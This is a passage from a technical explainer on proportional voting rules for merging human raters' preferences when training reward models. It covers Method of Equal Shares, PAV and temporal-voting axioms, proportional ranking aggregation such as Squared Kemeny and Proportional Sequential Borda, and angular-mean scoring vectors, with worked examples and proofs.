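The emoji supporters are one such group. They are cohesive on all ten prompts, so the theorem guarantees that at least one of them approves four winners, however the other six vote.

### Groups that agree only some of the time

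The proof relies on *S* always having a common answer to buy. If the members of *S* stop agreeing partway through the prompts, the guarantee can fail, as in Chandak and colleagues' example with eight raters and 16 prompts.

| Raters | Approve on prompts 1–10 | Approve on prompts 11–16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *a* | *c* |
| 2 | *a* | *d* |
| 3 | *a* | *e* |
| 4 to 8 | *b* | *b* |

Each decision costs 0.5. On the first ten prompts, *b* costs its five supporters 0.1 each, while *a* would cost its three supporters about 0.17 each. So *b* wins all ten, and raters 4 to 8 run out of money. The other three still have their full budgets but disagree on the last six prompts, so each buys two of them alone. EJR requires at least one of these three raters to approve three or more winners, because 10 × 3/8 rounds down to 3, but each approves only two.

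Together, the three raters won six of the 16 prompts, exactly their 3/8 share, but they won them late, and each of the three approved only two winners. PAV would choose *a* on six of the first ten prompts and *b* on the remaining ten of the 16. Raters 4 to 8 would still approve ten winners each, and the other three would approve six each. Sequential Phragmén, which doesn't let the larger group spend its whole budget early, chooses *a* on four of the first ten.

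Part of this weakness comes from deciding before all the votes are in. Elkind and colleagues proved that no semi-online rule can satisfy EJR.

MES can fail PJR too, and the result is worse for the minority. Suppose there are 100 raters with one unit each and ten prompts, so a decision costs 10 units. On the first seven prompts, 70 raters approve *a* and 30 approve *b*. On the last three, the 70 approve *c* and each of the 30 approves a different answer. The 70 buy the first seven prompts and run out of money. The 30 still have 30 units between them, but no two of them approve the same answer on the remaining prompts, so MES stops. Chandak and colleagues report that most of the usual completion rules then choose *c*. Under those rules, the 30 raters get no decisions, although PJR guarantees them two because they agreed on seven prompts.

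This cannot happen if MES itself decides every prompt. All the money is then spent, and each group has spent a share proportional to its size. If a group contains 30% of the raters, at least 30% of the winning answers have a supporter in it, even if its members never agree. Developers can therefore check whether MES stopped early and treat that as a warning.

The table lists the axioms that each rule always satisfies, according to Chandak and colleagues. The last entry under MES also draws on Elkind and colleagues.

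| Rule | What it needs to know | Weak PJR | PJR | Weak EJR | EJR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential Phragmén | Votes so far | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Method of Equal Shares | Votes so far and *T* | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Proportional Approval Voting | All votes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The counterexample for Sequential Phragmén has ten raters and ten prompts. Six raters approve *c* on every prompt, but the rule alternates between *a* and *b*, each of which some of the six also approve. Each of the six raters approves five winners, one fewer than the guarantee requires. Whether any online rule can satisfy Weak EJR is an open problem.

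Someone who receives a finished set of decisions may want to check that it is proportional without rerunning the rule. Elkind and colleagues showed that this check is coNP-complete in general for all six axioms, even the weak form of JR. Stronger axioms can be easier to check. *Strengthening Proportionality in Temporal Voting* (Phillips, Elkind and colleagues, 2025) defines EJR+, which implies EJR, can always be satisfied and has a fast test. *Full Justified Representation in Temporal Voting* (2026) adds fast algorithms for finding and checking outcomes under another axiom, FJR+.

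### What the budgets add to taking turns

*Online Temporal Voting* (Borodin and Lueger, 2026) analyses a far simpler rule that also divides the prompts fairly. Raters take turns, and each picks an answer they approve. With 1,000 prompts and ten raters, the four emoji supporters decide 400. The rule can fail even Weak JR when there are few rounds, but it approaches PJR as the number of rounds grows. Raters can't gain by lying, because each rater's vote counts only on their own turn. Datasets with one annotator per prompt already work much like this.

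The extra complexity of MES over taking turns is worthwhile only if it finds answers that raters agree on. A rater whose turn it is may pick an answer that nobody else likes, even when another answer they approve would please everyone. MES would favor the shared answer because it costs each rater less. Chandak and colleagues compared the rules in simulations where voters were placed in clusters on a plane and approved the nearest alternatives, with 1,000 trials of 50 rounds per setting. Taking turns gave the lowest average satisfaction in every setting. Choosing the most approved alternative each round gave the highest average, but in two of the four arrangements of clusters it left the bottom quarter of voters with almost nothing. The proportional rules avoided both problems. Among them, PAV usually had the best average, followed by Sequential Phragmén and then MES, but the gaps were small.

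They also used ballots from recent elections in 15 counties in California and Colorado, treating each contest on a ballot as a round. PAV distributed satisfaction more equally than the method actually used, which elects the most popular option, and average satisfaction was almost the same. Neither test used answers from a language model, but a third test, based on the Moral Machine survey of ethical dilemmas, used learned models of people's preferences.

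When raters agree, one of them can also gain by lying. In an example from Borodin and Lueger, three raters face four prompts, and each answer has a price of 3/4. All three like the same answer on the first three prompts and want different answers on the last. If they report honestly, each pays 1/4 three times, and nobody can afford the last prompt. If the third rater instead pretends to want something else on prompts 2 and 3, the other two still buy the shared answer, at 3/8 each. The third rater then has 3/4 left, enough to buy the last prompt alone, and gets four approved decisions instead of three. Misreporting never helps within a single prompt under MES, so this kind of free-riding requires a rater to plan ahead.

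### Unequal weights

MES can also handle raters or groups with different weights, provided that both the budgets and the charges scale with the weights. Peters notes that weighting voters differently is easy in a related proposal, where several language models vote on each piece of text.

Let rater *i* have weight *wᵢ*, with all the weights adding up to one. Each rater's starting budget is *wᵢ*, and each decision costs 1/*T*. The charge *ρ* is now a rate per unit of weight, and an answer *c* is affordable at that rate if

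$$\sum_{i \text{ approves } c} \min(b_i, \rho w_i) \;\geq\; \frac{1}{T}$$

The answer with the lowest rate wins. When all weights are equal, this is the original method with every amount divided by *n*.

Weak EJR still holds when raters have different weights, with a group's total weight in place of its share of the raters. If the weights are fractions, we can replace each rater with identical copies, choosing the number of copies so that all copies of all raters have the same weight. For example, a rater with weight 0.3 could become three copies with weight 0.1 each. Copies of the same rater cast the same votes and make the same payments, so the unweighted theorem applies to them. A group with total weight *W* that is cohesive on all *T* prompts therefore has a member who approves at least *WT* winning answers, rounded down.

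Scaling the budgets by weight, but not the charges, would penalise light raters for agreeing with heavy ones. Suppose two raters have budgets equal to their weights, 0.9 and 0.1, and face 20 prompts priced at 0.05 each. They agree on the first ten and disagree on the rest. If they split the price of each shared decision equally, the lighter rater pays 0.025 each time, runs out of money after four decisions and wins none of the disputed prompts. If the charges are scaled too, the lighter rater pays 0.005 for each of the ten shared decisions and has 0.05 left, enough to win one disputed prompt.

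Even in the scaled version, the order of the prompts affects the outcome here. If the disputed prompts come first, the heavier rater wins all ten. This doesn't violate Weak EJR, because the lighter rater still approves the ten shared decisions and was guaranteed only two. As in the five-answer Borda example, decisions everybody agrees on count towards the minority's share.

A group can also vote as a single rater with the group's weight. The emoji example then has two voters, with weights 0.6 and 0.4, and the split is still six prompts to four. Developers who do this need an agreed set of groups and a way to settle each group's vote. Neither is needed when raters vote individually.

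### From rankings to approvals

The data for reward training is usually comparisons or rankings, so developers have to convert it into a form MES can use. The choice of conversion can change the winners completely, as the three-answer version of the example shows. There are again ten prompts, and six raters rank the answers none > one > many, while four rank them many > one > none.

The simplest way to convert rankings into approvals is to count each rater's *k* highest-ranked answers as approved. If *k* is 1, "none" wins six prompts and "many" wins four. If *k* is 2, all ten raters approve the single emoji, which costs them 1/10 each and wins every time. Both results satisfy Weak EJR, but for different definitions of approval. A small *k* protects only groups that share a favourite. Raising *k* finds more compromises, but raters then count as satisfied under the guarantee with answers they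 may only tolerate.

*Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026) proves that EJR cannot always hold at every cutoff at once, so developers cannot always avoid the choice by requiring it at all of them. The emoji raters show why. With *k* = 1, the guarantees for the two groups force a split of six "none" and four "many". With *k* = 2, all ten raters form one cohesive group, so at least one rater's top two answers must include the winner on all ten prompts. Under the six-to-four split, no rater's top two include the winner on more than six. PJR holds at both cutoffs here because it allows a different rater to be satisfied on each prompt.

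**Expanding approvals.** On each prompt, this method first checks whether the raters who rank some answer first can pay for it. If they can't, it counts both first and second choices, and so on down the rankings. With ten prompts, one group or the other can always afford its favourite, so the result is the same as with *k* = 1. With two prompts, a decision costs 5. The six raters buy "none" on the first prompt, which leaves them with a total of 1, while the other four still have 4. Neither group can afford its favourite on the second prompt, but all ten raters together have exactly 5 and buy the single emoji.

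In committee elections, rules of this kind protect solid coalitions, which are groups whose members all rank the same set of options above everything else, though not necessarily in the same order. This PJR-style guarantee applies to the group as a whole and doesn't ensure that any one member does well. *Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences* develops an online rule for solid coalitions when decisions are made one after another.

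**Borda utilities.** The third conversion keeps the whole ranking. A rater's utility for an answer is the number of Borda points they give it, and each supporter pays *ρ* for every point. In the example, "none" is worth 12 points to the raters in total, the single emoji 10 and "many" 8. "None" is therefore cheapest per point and wins six prompts. By then the larger group has run out of money, so "many" wins the other four. The single emoji never wins, although every rater gives it a point.

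The guarantee is also weaker with utilities. *Streamlining Equal Shares* (2025), which deals with city budgets, defines a relaxed axiom called EJR up to one project, which requires that at least one member of a cohesive group would reach the guaranteed utility if the city added one more project the group agrees on. Prompts differ from city projects in that each prompt allows only one winner. Chandak and colleagues leave utilities and rankings in their model to future work. Borda points also depend on the sampled answers, so adding a few bad ones can change what each rater pays.

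With any of these conversions, MES picks a single winner for each prompt. A reward model can learn from this by treating the winner as better than each of the other answers, but MES does not rank those other answers against each other.

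## Proportionality inside each ranking: Borda with budgets

Developers can require the merged ranking for each prompt to reflect every group. This gives them a full ranking without tracking raters across prompts, so different people can rate different prompts, and the order of the prompts no longer matters. But each prompt needs several answers and several raters who each rank every answer.

### How much of a ranking a group can claim

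Lederer, Peters and Wąs (2024), in *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings*, proposed judging a merged ranking by whether each input ranking gets roughly its entitlement in pairs. Lederer (2025), in *Proportional Representation in Rank Aggregation*, turned this into an exact requirement called unanimous proportional justified representation (uPJR). For every input ranking ≻ with weight *α*, the output ▷ must satisfy

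$$u(\succ, \triangleright) \;\geq\; \left\lfloor \alpha \binom{m}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where *u* is the pairwise agreement of the two rankings, and the binomial coefficient, *m*(*m* − 1)/2, is the number of pairs among *m* answers. The word "unanimous" is there because the requirement protects only raters who submit identical rankings.

Rounding down matters when there are few answers. Raters commonly choose between two answers, which make only one pair, so a 40% group can claim nothing and uPJR gives no protection. The same group can claim one of the three pairs when there are three answers, four of ten when there are five, and 14 of 36 when there are nine.

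### Averaging the rankings

The Squared Kemeny rule was the first attempt to meet this target. It squares each input ranking's number of disagreements with a possible output, then picks the output with the smallest weighted total. The ordinary Kemeny rule adds up the disagreements without squaring them.

Squaring the number of disagreements turns a majority rule into something like an average. Suppose two groups with weights 0.6 and 0.4 rank five answers in opposite orders. An output that disagrees with the larger group on *d* of the 10 pairs disagrees with the smaller group on the other 10 − *d*. Ordinary Kemeny sets *d* to 0. The squared cost is 0.6*d*² + 0.4(10 − *d*)², which is lowest when *d* is 4, so the output agrees with the larger group on six pairs and with the smaller on four.

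Lederer, Peters and Wąs demonstrate this with six hotels in New Haven, ranked once by price and once by guests' scores. The two rankings disagree on ten pairs of hotels, and each tenth of the weight moved from price to score swaps exactly one of those pairs in the combined ranking. They prove that Squared Kemeny always divides the disputed pairs between two rankings in proportion to weight, up to rounding. It's also the only rule that does so among those that assign a penalty to each combination of input and output rankings and minimise the weighted total.

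The proportionality breaks down with more groups. Lederer's counterexample has four.

| 10% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x₁* | *x₁* | *x₂* | *x₃* |
| *x₂* | *x₅* | *x₅* | *x₄* |
| *x₃* | *x₄* | *x₄* | *x₅* |
| *x₄* | *x₃* | *x₃* | *x₂* |
| *x₅* | *x₂* | *x₁* | *x₁* |

Squared Kemeny returns *x₅, x₄, x₃, x₂, x₁*, the exact reverse of the 10% group's ranking, so that group gets none of the pairs, though it can claim one. Leaving *x₁* aside, the first two columns rank the answers in opposite orders, and so do the last two. The last two have equal weight, but the second has three times the weight of the first, which pulls the output towards *x₅, x₄, x₃, x₂*. The last two groups pull *x₁* down because both rank it at the bottom. Swapping the last two answers in the output would give the 10% group its pair and reduce its contribution to the weighted sum of squared swap distances from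 10 to 8.1, but the total would rise from 20.2 to 20.4.

Lederer constructs similar profiles for every number of answers above five, in which a ranking is entitled to *m*/5 pairs and gets none. Lederer, Peters and Wąs had already computed that with six answers the rule can reverse a ranking that carries about 17% of the weight. They also show that with many answers it cannot reverse a ranking that carries more than 25%.

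Squared Kemeny is also NP-hard to compute, even with four equally weighted rankings. This is a minor drawback for reward training, because a computer can try all 362,880 possible orders of nine answers.

### Buying places in the ranking

Lederer's Proportional Sequential Borda rule (PSB) fills the ranking from the top and charges groups for the places they influence.

1. Give each input ranking a budget equal to its weight times the number of pairs.
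2. Compute the Borda scores of the remaining answers, using the current budgets as weights. The answer with the highest score takes the next place.
3. The price of place *i* is *m* − *i*, the number of answers that the winner now beats. Each ranking pays a part of the price proportional to its contribution to the winner's score, or its whole budget if that is less.
4. Remove the winner and repeat.

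If *b* is a ranking's current budget, *u* the number of remaining rivals it places below the winner, and *U* the winner's total score, the payment is

$$\min\left( (m-i)\,\frac{b\,u}{U},\; b \right)$$

The table follows the rule when 60% of the weight is on *a, b, c, d, e* and 40% on the reverse.

| Place | Budget of the 60% | Budget of the 40% | Winner and score | Price | Payer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
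| 1 | 6 | 4 | *a*, 24 | 4 | the 60% |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | *e*, 12 | 3 | the 40% |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | *b*, 4 | 2 | the 60% |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | *d*, 1 | 1 | the 40% |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | *c* | 0 | nobody |

The output is *a, e, b, d, c*. It agrees with the larger group on six pairs and with the smaller group on four, exactly as many as each is entitled to, whereas ordinary Borda agrees with the smaller group on none. In this example, each winner is one group's favourite among the remaining answers and the other group's last choice, so one group always pays the full price from its budget.

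When both groups gain from a placement, they share its price. In the five-answer example with some shared tastes, the larger group ranks the answers *x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, x₅* and the smaller group ranks them *x₄, x₅, x₁, x₃, x₂*. The first winner is *x₁*, with 24 points from the larger group and 8 from the smaller, so they pay 3 and 1. Both groups then have 3 left and equal influence on second place, which goes to *x₄*. The final ranking is *x₁, x₄, x₂, x₅, x₃*. It agrees with the smaller group on three of the seven disputed pairs, compared with two under ordinary Borda and a proportional share of 2.8.

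On the profile where Squared Kemeny fails, PSB also ranks *x₅* first. The 10% group gains nothing from that and keeps its whole budget of 1, while the other three groups spend from theirs. *x₃* and *x₄* then tie for second place, and *x₁* comes third whichever wins. The 10% group ends up with four pairs if *x₃* wins and two if *x₄* does.

### Why the payments guarantee a share

Lederer's proof that PSB always satisfies uPJR rests on two facts about the payments.

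First, a ranking's payment is never more than one unit for each pair it gains. A ranking with budget *b* gives (*m* − *i*)*b* points to its highest-placed remaining answer, so the winner's score *U* is at least (*m* − *i*)*b*. Substituting this into the payment formula gives a payment of at most *u*, the number of pairs the ranking gains from the placement.

Second, less than one unit is left over in total. The winner's score is at least the average score, which keeps every payment within budget while four or more answers remain, so the groups pay those prices in full. When three answers remain, the budgets add up to 3. The groups spend at least half of that on the next place and at least half of the remainder on the place after it, leaving at most 0.75.

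Suppose a ranking starts with a budget of at least *ℓ* but agrees with the output on only *ℓ* − 1 pairs. By the first fact, it has spent at most *ℓ* − 1, so at least one unit of its budget remains, which contradicts the second fact.

Lederer calls an output rank-priceable if some set of payments could account for it in this way. Each ranking must stay within its budget and pay no more for a placement than it gains in pairs, no place can collect more than its price, and less than one unit can be left over. This is a stricter test than uPJR. In one example, six groups of equal weight all rank *x₅* last, and each can claim one of the ten pairs. The output *x₄, x₅, x₁, x₂, x₃* satisfies uPJR because every group gets the pair *x₄* over *x₅*, even though everyone's last choice comes second. It isn't rank-priceable, because no group gains anything from the placement of *x₅*, so none can pay for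 it and 3 of the 10 units remain unspent. PSB can never produce such an output.

### Groups whose members rank differently

Raters with similar tastes rarely submit identical rankings. If only one of 100 raters submits a particular ranking of nine answers, that ranking has a claim to 0.36 pairs, which rounds down to zero. When every rater's ranking is unique, uPJR may guarantee nothing to any rater.

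Strong proportional justified representation (sPJR) applies to any group of rankings, similar or not. If the group's total weight is *α*, at least a fraction *α* of the output's pairs, rounded down, must each agree with some ranking in the group. PSB can violate this, as Lederer shows with a counterexample of 26 answers: *y*, four *x*'s and 21 *z*'s. Four rankings with a combined weight of about 90% place the *x*'s first, then *y*, then the *z*'s, but each puts a different *x* on top. The remaining rankings put *y* first, then the *z*'s, then the *x*'s.

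The larger group's points are spread over the four *x*'s, so *y* wins the first place. Each of the four rankings then pays about 5.5 units, well below the 21 pairs it gains. But all four gain the same 21 pairs, those between *y* and the *z*'s, and together they pay about 22.1 units for them, more than one unit per pair. At the end, they agree with the output on 292 of the 325 pairs, one fewer than the 293 they can claim.

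The Flow-adjusting Borda rule (FB) prevents this by selling each pair separately. It chooses winners as PSB does, but the price of a place is one unit for each rival the winner beats, and only rankings that put the winner above that rival can contribute to that unit. FB calculates the payments as a flow through a network. Money flows from each ranking, up to its budget, to the rivals it places below the winner, and each rival can absorb one unit. FB finds a maximum flow, which moves as much money as the network allows. If there are several, it picks one that minimizes the highest payment relative to budget and pairs gained. The resulting payments match PSB's whenever PSB's would not overcharge any group.

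Lederer's smaller example shows the adjustment. Two rankings with weight 0.35 each start with *x₂* and *x₃*, in either order, and continue *x₁, x₄, x₅*. Two others with weight 0.15 each start *x₁, x₄, x₅* and end with *x₂* and *x₃*, in either order. *x₁* takes first place on a tie-break, at a price of 4. The two heavier rankings place it above only *x₄* and *x₅*, so under FB they pay 2 units between them, compared with about 2.15 under PSB. The budget they save puts *x₃* above *x₄* in the result, as both of them rank it, whereas PSB reverses that order.

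FB satisfies sPJR by the same argument as before, applied to pairs and groups instead of places and single rankings. Lederer calls the corresponding condition pair-priceability. sPJR is a fairly weak guarantee, though, because a pair counts towards a group's total if any one member agrees with it. If a group contains two opposite rankings, every pair counts, however few pairs its other members agree with.

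Lederer therefore also proves a bound on the members' average agreement. Under both PSB and FB, a group with total weight *α* agrees with the output, on average, on at least

$$\frac{\alpha}{4}\binom{m}{2} - \frac{3}{16}$$

pairs. For a 40% group and nine answers, that is about 3.4 pairs out of 36, far below the 14 that the same weight can claim if its members submit identical rankings.

This bound is stronger than the one known for Squared Kemeny, as Lederer says, but only for groups with less than about 29% of the weight. The Squared Kemeny bound is a fraction 1 − 1/(2√*α*) of all pairs, apart from a term that becomes negligible when there are many answers. It gives no guarantee to groups with 25% of the weight or less, but it guarantees a 40% group about 21% of the pairs, compared with 10% under the PSB bound. Both bounds are worst-case guarantees, and either rule may do better in practice.

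### A version that stays closer to the majority

The Ranked Method of Equal Shares (RMES) lets a group keep its full influence until its money runs short, whereas under PSB a group's influence on the next decision shrinks with every payment. RMES does this by applying the purchase rule of the Method of Equal Shares, in which charges depend on the initial budgets. It also caps each payment at the number of pairs gained, so that no ranking pays for more than it receives.

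RMES still satisfies uPJR, but the minority's gains come later in the ranking. Lederer proves that RMES fills the first quarter of the places, rounded down, with the same answers as repeatedly taking the Borda winner without charging anyone. Those places determine the order of about 7/16 of all pairs. With eight answers and two opposed groups split 60 to 40, RMES gives the first two places to the larger group's two favourites, while PSB gives second place to the smaller group's favourite. In return, RMES has a better bound on average agreement across the whole population, about 30% of the pairs when there are many answers, compared with 25% for PSB.

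### How much agreement chance provides

A random ranking of the answers would agree with each rater on half of the pairs on average, which is higher than both of those percentages. So any group with less than half the weight would expect more than its entitlement without having had any influence.

With five answers, a random order meets the 40% group's claim to four pairs 76% of the time. The test is even easier to pass when the population is split into many small groups. If ten groups have 10% each and all rank the answers differently, each can claim one pair. An output fails only if it is the reverse of one of the ten rankings, and a random order avoids that about 92% of the time. Unanimous justified representation (uJR), a weaker condition in Lederer's paper, requires only that the output agree on at least one pair with every ranking that has enough weight to claim one. A rule can satisfy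 it by returning the reverse of the ranking with the least support.

Meeting a minority's entitlement is therefore weak evidence that a rule has taken account of the minority. It is much harder to meet the entitlements of two opposed groups at once, because the output disagrees with one group on every pair where it agrees with the other. In the 60 to 40 example, the output must agree with the majority on exactly six pairs and with the minority on exactly four, which a random order does only one time in six.

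When groups partly agree, their shared preferences count towards both groups' entitlements, so *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) also measures agreement on the contested pairs alone. Random orders still give a 40% group half of these pairs on average, but this measure also shows the larger group's loss, since it gets 50% instead of 60%. Developers who use this measure should look for shares close to each group's weight, and treat a minority share above its weight as a warning.

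Unlike a randomly shuffled list, PSB offers a guarantee for every profile, and its output responds to the weights. If the two opposed groups change from 60 and 40 to 80 and 20, the output changes from *a, e, b, d, c* to *a, b, e, c, d*, and the groups agree with it on eight and two pairs respectively, instead of six and four.

### Who gets the top answer

Pairwise agreement gives every pair equal weight, but reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards the answers with the highest reward. Lederer acknowledges that the first position often matters more than the others.

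uPJR leaves the top answer almost completely open. In the opposed 60 to 40 example, 20 of the 120 possible rankings agree with the groups on six and four pairs, and each of the five answers comes first in at least one of them. *e, a, b, c, d* qualifies, although 60% of the raters consider *e* the worst answer. Squared Kemeny treats all 20 as tied.

PSB settles the question in the larger group's favour. Nobody has spent any budget before the first round, so the top answer is always the ordinary Borda winner. When two groups are exactly opposed, that winner is the larger group's favourite on every prompt. The smaller group's four pairs in *a, e, b, d, c* all concern the order of the answers below *a*. In the three-answer emoji example, PSB ranks the plain answer first, the one with many emojis second, and the one with a single emoji last, even though nobody ranked the single emoji last. The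 emoji lovers get one pair out of three.

Lederer also describes a version of PSB that fills the ranking from the bottom. It gives an answer more Borda points the lower it is ranked, puts the answer with the most points in the last free place, and deducts from the budgets of the rankings that place it low. The proportionality guarantees are the same, but the emoji example gives one, none, many, and the example with five answers gives *c, b, d, a, e*. The top answer is now the one that both groups rank in the middle.

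Aziz, Lederer and colleagues (2024), in *Committee Monotonicity and Proportional Representation for Ranked Preferences*, object that Squared Kemeny is proportional only over the whole ranking. They require the first *k* answers to form a proportional committee for every *k*. In the stricter of their two versions, if a group with more than *ℓ*/(*k* + 1) of the weight ranks some set of answers above all others, the first *k* must include at least *ℓ* of those answers, or all of them if there are fewer than *ℓ*. Their Solid Coalition Refinement rule meets this requirement by repeatedly adding an answer for the most under-represented group. Any ranking that meets it also comes close to uPJR, since the number of pairs on which it agrees with an input ranking of weight *α* is at most (1 − *α*)*m*/2 short of a fraction *α* of all pairs.

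In the 60 to 40 example, this requirement fixes the first three places as *a, e, b*, the same as PSB. But it can place compromise answers low in the ranking. *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings* (Micha and Kizilkaya, 2026) gives an example with four equal groups that each rank a different answer first and all rank *x* second. The first four places must go to the four favourites, so *x* comes last of five, whereas Borda and PSB both put it first.

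Micha and Kizilkaya also develop a standard based on vetoes, an idea the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981 for choosing a single winner. A group can block an answer from first place if that answer, together with every answer that at least one member ranks below it, makes up a smaller share of all the answers than the group's share of the weight. The 40% group can block *a* because all its members rank *a* last, and *a* alone is only 20% of the answers. The larger group can block *d* and *e*, which leaves *b* and *c*. With the three emoji answers, only the single emoji survives.

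So the committee requirement requires *a* in first place, and the veto requirement rules it out. The committee requirement gives a group its favourites once there are enough places, while the veto requirement keeps a group's worst answers away from the top. When only one place matters, a 40% group can't expect to fill it with its own favourite, and only the veto gives it any say. The veto also depends on which answers the developers sampled. If they sampled just one plain answer and one with emojis, the plain answer is half of the list, and 40% of the weight is too little to block it.

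Merging the raters' rankings into several output rankings would let the top answer vary, but a single reward can represent only one of those rankings. *Proportionality in Ranking Compression* (2026) studies such sets of output rankings. Under one of its conditions, the share of output rankings placing one option above another should roughly match the share of voters who do.

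## Proportionality in a fixed scoring function

A reward model is a single scoring function that developers apply to every prompt. PSB merges the rankings for each prompt separately, and often no single function could produce all the rankings it returns. Developers can instead choose one function whose rankings, on average over many prompts but not necessarily on each one, agree with each group on a share of the pairs proportional to the group's size. Anyone can then see the function's weights, which are the same for every prompt. This approach also works when each prompt has only two answers, a case in which proportionality within a ranking guarantees nothing to a group of 40%.

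### Scores, vectors and angles

An answer's score is again a weighted sum of its features, and a scoring vector *θ* lists the weights. Ge and colleagues justify this simplification by splitting a reward model into a network that turns a prompt and answer into a list of numbers and a last step that takes a weighted sum of them. If developers keep the network fixed, the reward is linear in the numbers it produces.

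Doubling every weight leaves all rankings unchanged, so only the direction of a vector matters. Suppose the raters fall into types, where type *i* has a share *αᵢ* of the total weight and its own preferred vector *θᵢ*. Baharav, Boehmer, Flanigan and Wittmann set a standard for the common vector *θ* in *The End Justifies the Mean*, published in May 2026. They call it long-run individual proportionality. Over random batches *X* of *m* answers, every type must satisfy

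$$\mathbb{E}_X\big[\,\text{pairwise agreement of } \theta \text{ and } \theta_i\,\big] \;\geq\; \alpha_i \binom{m}{2}$$

They score a rule by dividing the left side by the right side for the worst-off type. A score of 1 means every type gets at least its entitlement.

Expected agreement depends on the angle between two vectors. How a vector orders two answers depends only on the difference between their feature lists, and in particular on which side of a dividing line at right angles to the vector that difference falls. Two vectors disagree when the difference falls in one of the two wedges between their dividing lines, and each wedge is as wide as the angle between the vectors. If differences are equally likely to point in any direction, then

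$$\text{share of pairs agreed} = \frac{180^\circ - \text{angle}}{180^\circ}$$

Two vectors pointing the same way rank every pair of items the same, vectors at right angles agree on half the pairs, and opposite vectors agree on none. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton proved this for two items at a time in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023), and Baharav and colleagues extended it to batches of any size.

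### Averaging the vectors

The obvious way to combine the vectors is to take their weighted average. Noothigattu and colleagues proposed this in 2018 for the Moral Machine, a survey in which millions of people chose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident.

Feffer and colleagues examined how averaging affects a minority when each of two groups has a single vector. The minority wins a share of the disputed pairs equal to the angle between the average and the majority's vector, divided by the angle between the two groups' vectors. That share is always smaller than the minority's share of the population, and it shrinks as the angle between the groups grows. If the groups are exactly opposed and split 60 to 40, the average points in the majority's direction, so the majority wins every disputed pair.

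Averaging is worse still when groups misreport their vectors. Suppose the true vectors of a 60% majority and a 40% minority are 120 degrees apart. The majority can report a vector rotated about 42 degrees from its true one, away from the minority's. The minority's best reply is a vector at right angles to the majority's true one, and the average of the two reports then points in the same direction as the majority's true vector. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute whenever the two groups settle on reports that neither wants to change. With a 60 to 40 split, such a pair of reports exists only if the true vectors are less than about 138 degrees apart.

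They also considered replacing the average. Taking the median weight for each feature removes the incentive to lie in their two-group setting, but the majority then wins every dispute, even when everybody is honest. Using the vector of one person picked at random also removes the incentive and gives the minority its proportional share in expectation, but that single draw then determines every later decision.

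### The angular mean

Baharav and colleagues use the angular mean, the vector with the smallest weighted sum of squared angles to the types' own vectors:

$$\theta_{\text{ang}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_i \alpha_i \,\angle(\theta, \theta_i)^2$$

The arithmetic mean also minimises a sum of squares, but of the straight-line distances between the vectors' tips. Once two vectors are nearly opposite, their tips are almost as far apart as they can be, so moving further from an opposed minority adds little to the total. Going from 150 to 170 degrees raises the squared distance by only 6%, but the squared angle by 28%.

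Suppose two types have weights 0.6 and 0.4, and their vectors are 170 degrees apart. The arithmetic mean lies about 19 degrees from the majority's vector and 151 from the minority's, so it agrees with the minority on about 16% of pairs. The angular mean minimises 0.6*a*² + 0.4(170 − *a*)², where *a* is its angle from the majority's vector. This gives *a* = 68, so the angular mean lies 102 degrees from the minority's vector and agrees with the minority on about 43% of pairs. Agreement with the majority falls from about 90% to 62%, which is still above the majority's entitlement of 60%.

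The table repeats the calculation for other angles. The last two columns leave out pairs on which both types agree.

| Angle between the types | Pairs agreed with the 40%, arithmetic mean | Pairs agreed with the 40%, angular mean | Disputes won by the 40%, arithmetic mean | Disputes won by the 40%, angular mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 69% | 70% | 37% | 40% |
| 120° | 56% | 60% | 34% | 40% |
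| 150° | 38% | 50% | 26% | 40% |
| 170° | 16% | 43% | 11% | 40% |
| 180° | 0% | 40% | 0% | 40% |

With two types, the angular mean always divides the angle between them in proportion to their weights, so each type wins exactly its share of the disputes. The choice of mean matters little until the types are far apart. For example, the arithmetic mean still meets the minority's entitlement when the types are 147 degrees apart.

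The minority may gain less than these percentages suggest. Suppose the first feature measures how few emojis an answer has and the second how short it is. The majority cares only about the first, so its vector is (1, 0). The minority wants emojis and slightly prefers short answers, so its vector is about (−0.98, 0.17). The angular mean is about (0.37, 0.93), which gives brevity two and a half times as much weight as having few emojis, although 60% of the raters don't care about brevity and the rest care far more about emojis. It still rewards having few emojis, so an answer with more emojis can win only by being shorter. The minority gets its share of the disputes, but only where length happens to favour its side, which resembles the agreement that a random order would provide.

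When the types are exactly opposed, every vector 72 degrees from the majority's is an equally good angular mean. Most of the weight then goes to a feature unrelated to the dispute, and the tie-breaking rule determines which one.

### Why no type ends up too far away

When there are more than two types, the main theorem guarantees that the angular mean lies within (1 − *αᵢ*) · 180 degrees of each type *i*'s vector. A type with 40% of the weight is at most 108 degrees away, so the common ranking agrees with it on at least 40% of pairs on average, by the agreement formula. Mathematicians already knew this bound for vectors in a plane, and Baharav and colleagues proved it for any number of features.

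Their proof assumes the opposite and finds a vector with a smaller sum.

1. Suppose the angular mean is *l* degrees from the vector of a type with weight *α*, and *l* is greater than 180(1 − *α*). Rotate the mean by *r* = 360*α* degrees along the great circle through both vectors, starting away from the type's vector so that it approaches from the far side of the sphere.
2. Angles on a sphere grow no faster than the same triangle would allow on a flat surface. This limits each type's new squared angle to the old one, plus *r*², plus a term that depends on whether the rotation starts towards that type or away from it. These last terms cancel in the weighted sum, because at a minimum a small move in any direction has no first-order effect.
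3. The type in question also benefits from the approach round the far side. Altogether, the weighted sum changes by at most

$$r^2 - 720\,\alpha\,(r + l - 180)$$

4. With *r* = 360*α*, this is negative whenever *l* is greater than 180(1 − *α*). The rotated vector would have a smaller sum, so the original vector could not have been the angular mean.

The angular mean has no known formula when there are many types. Computers approximate it by starting from the arithmetic mean and adjusting the vector step by step, but this method can miss the minimum if the types are widely scattered.

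As the number of answers per prompt grows, the single vector that minimises the expected Squared Kemeny objective approaches the angular mean. But with only two answers per prompt, each type disagrees on either zero pairs or one, so squaring changes nothing. The rule then minimises the sum of unsquared angles, and for two opposed types it returns the majority's vector.

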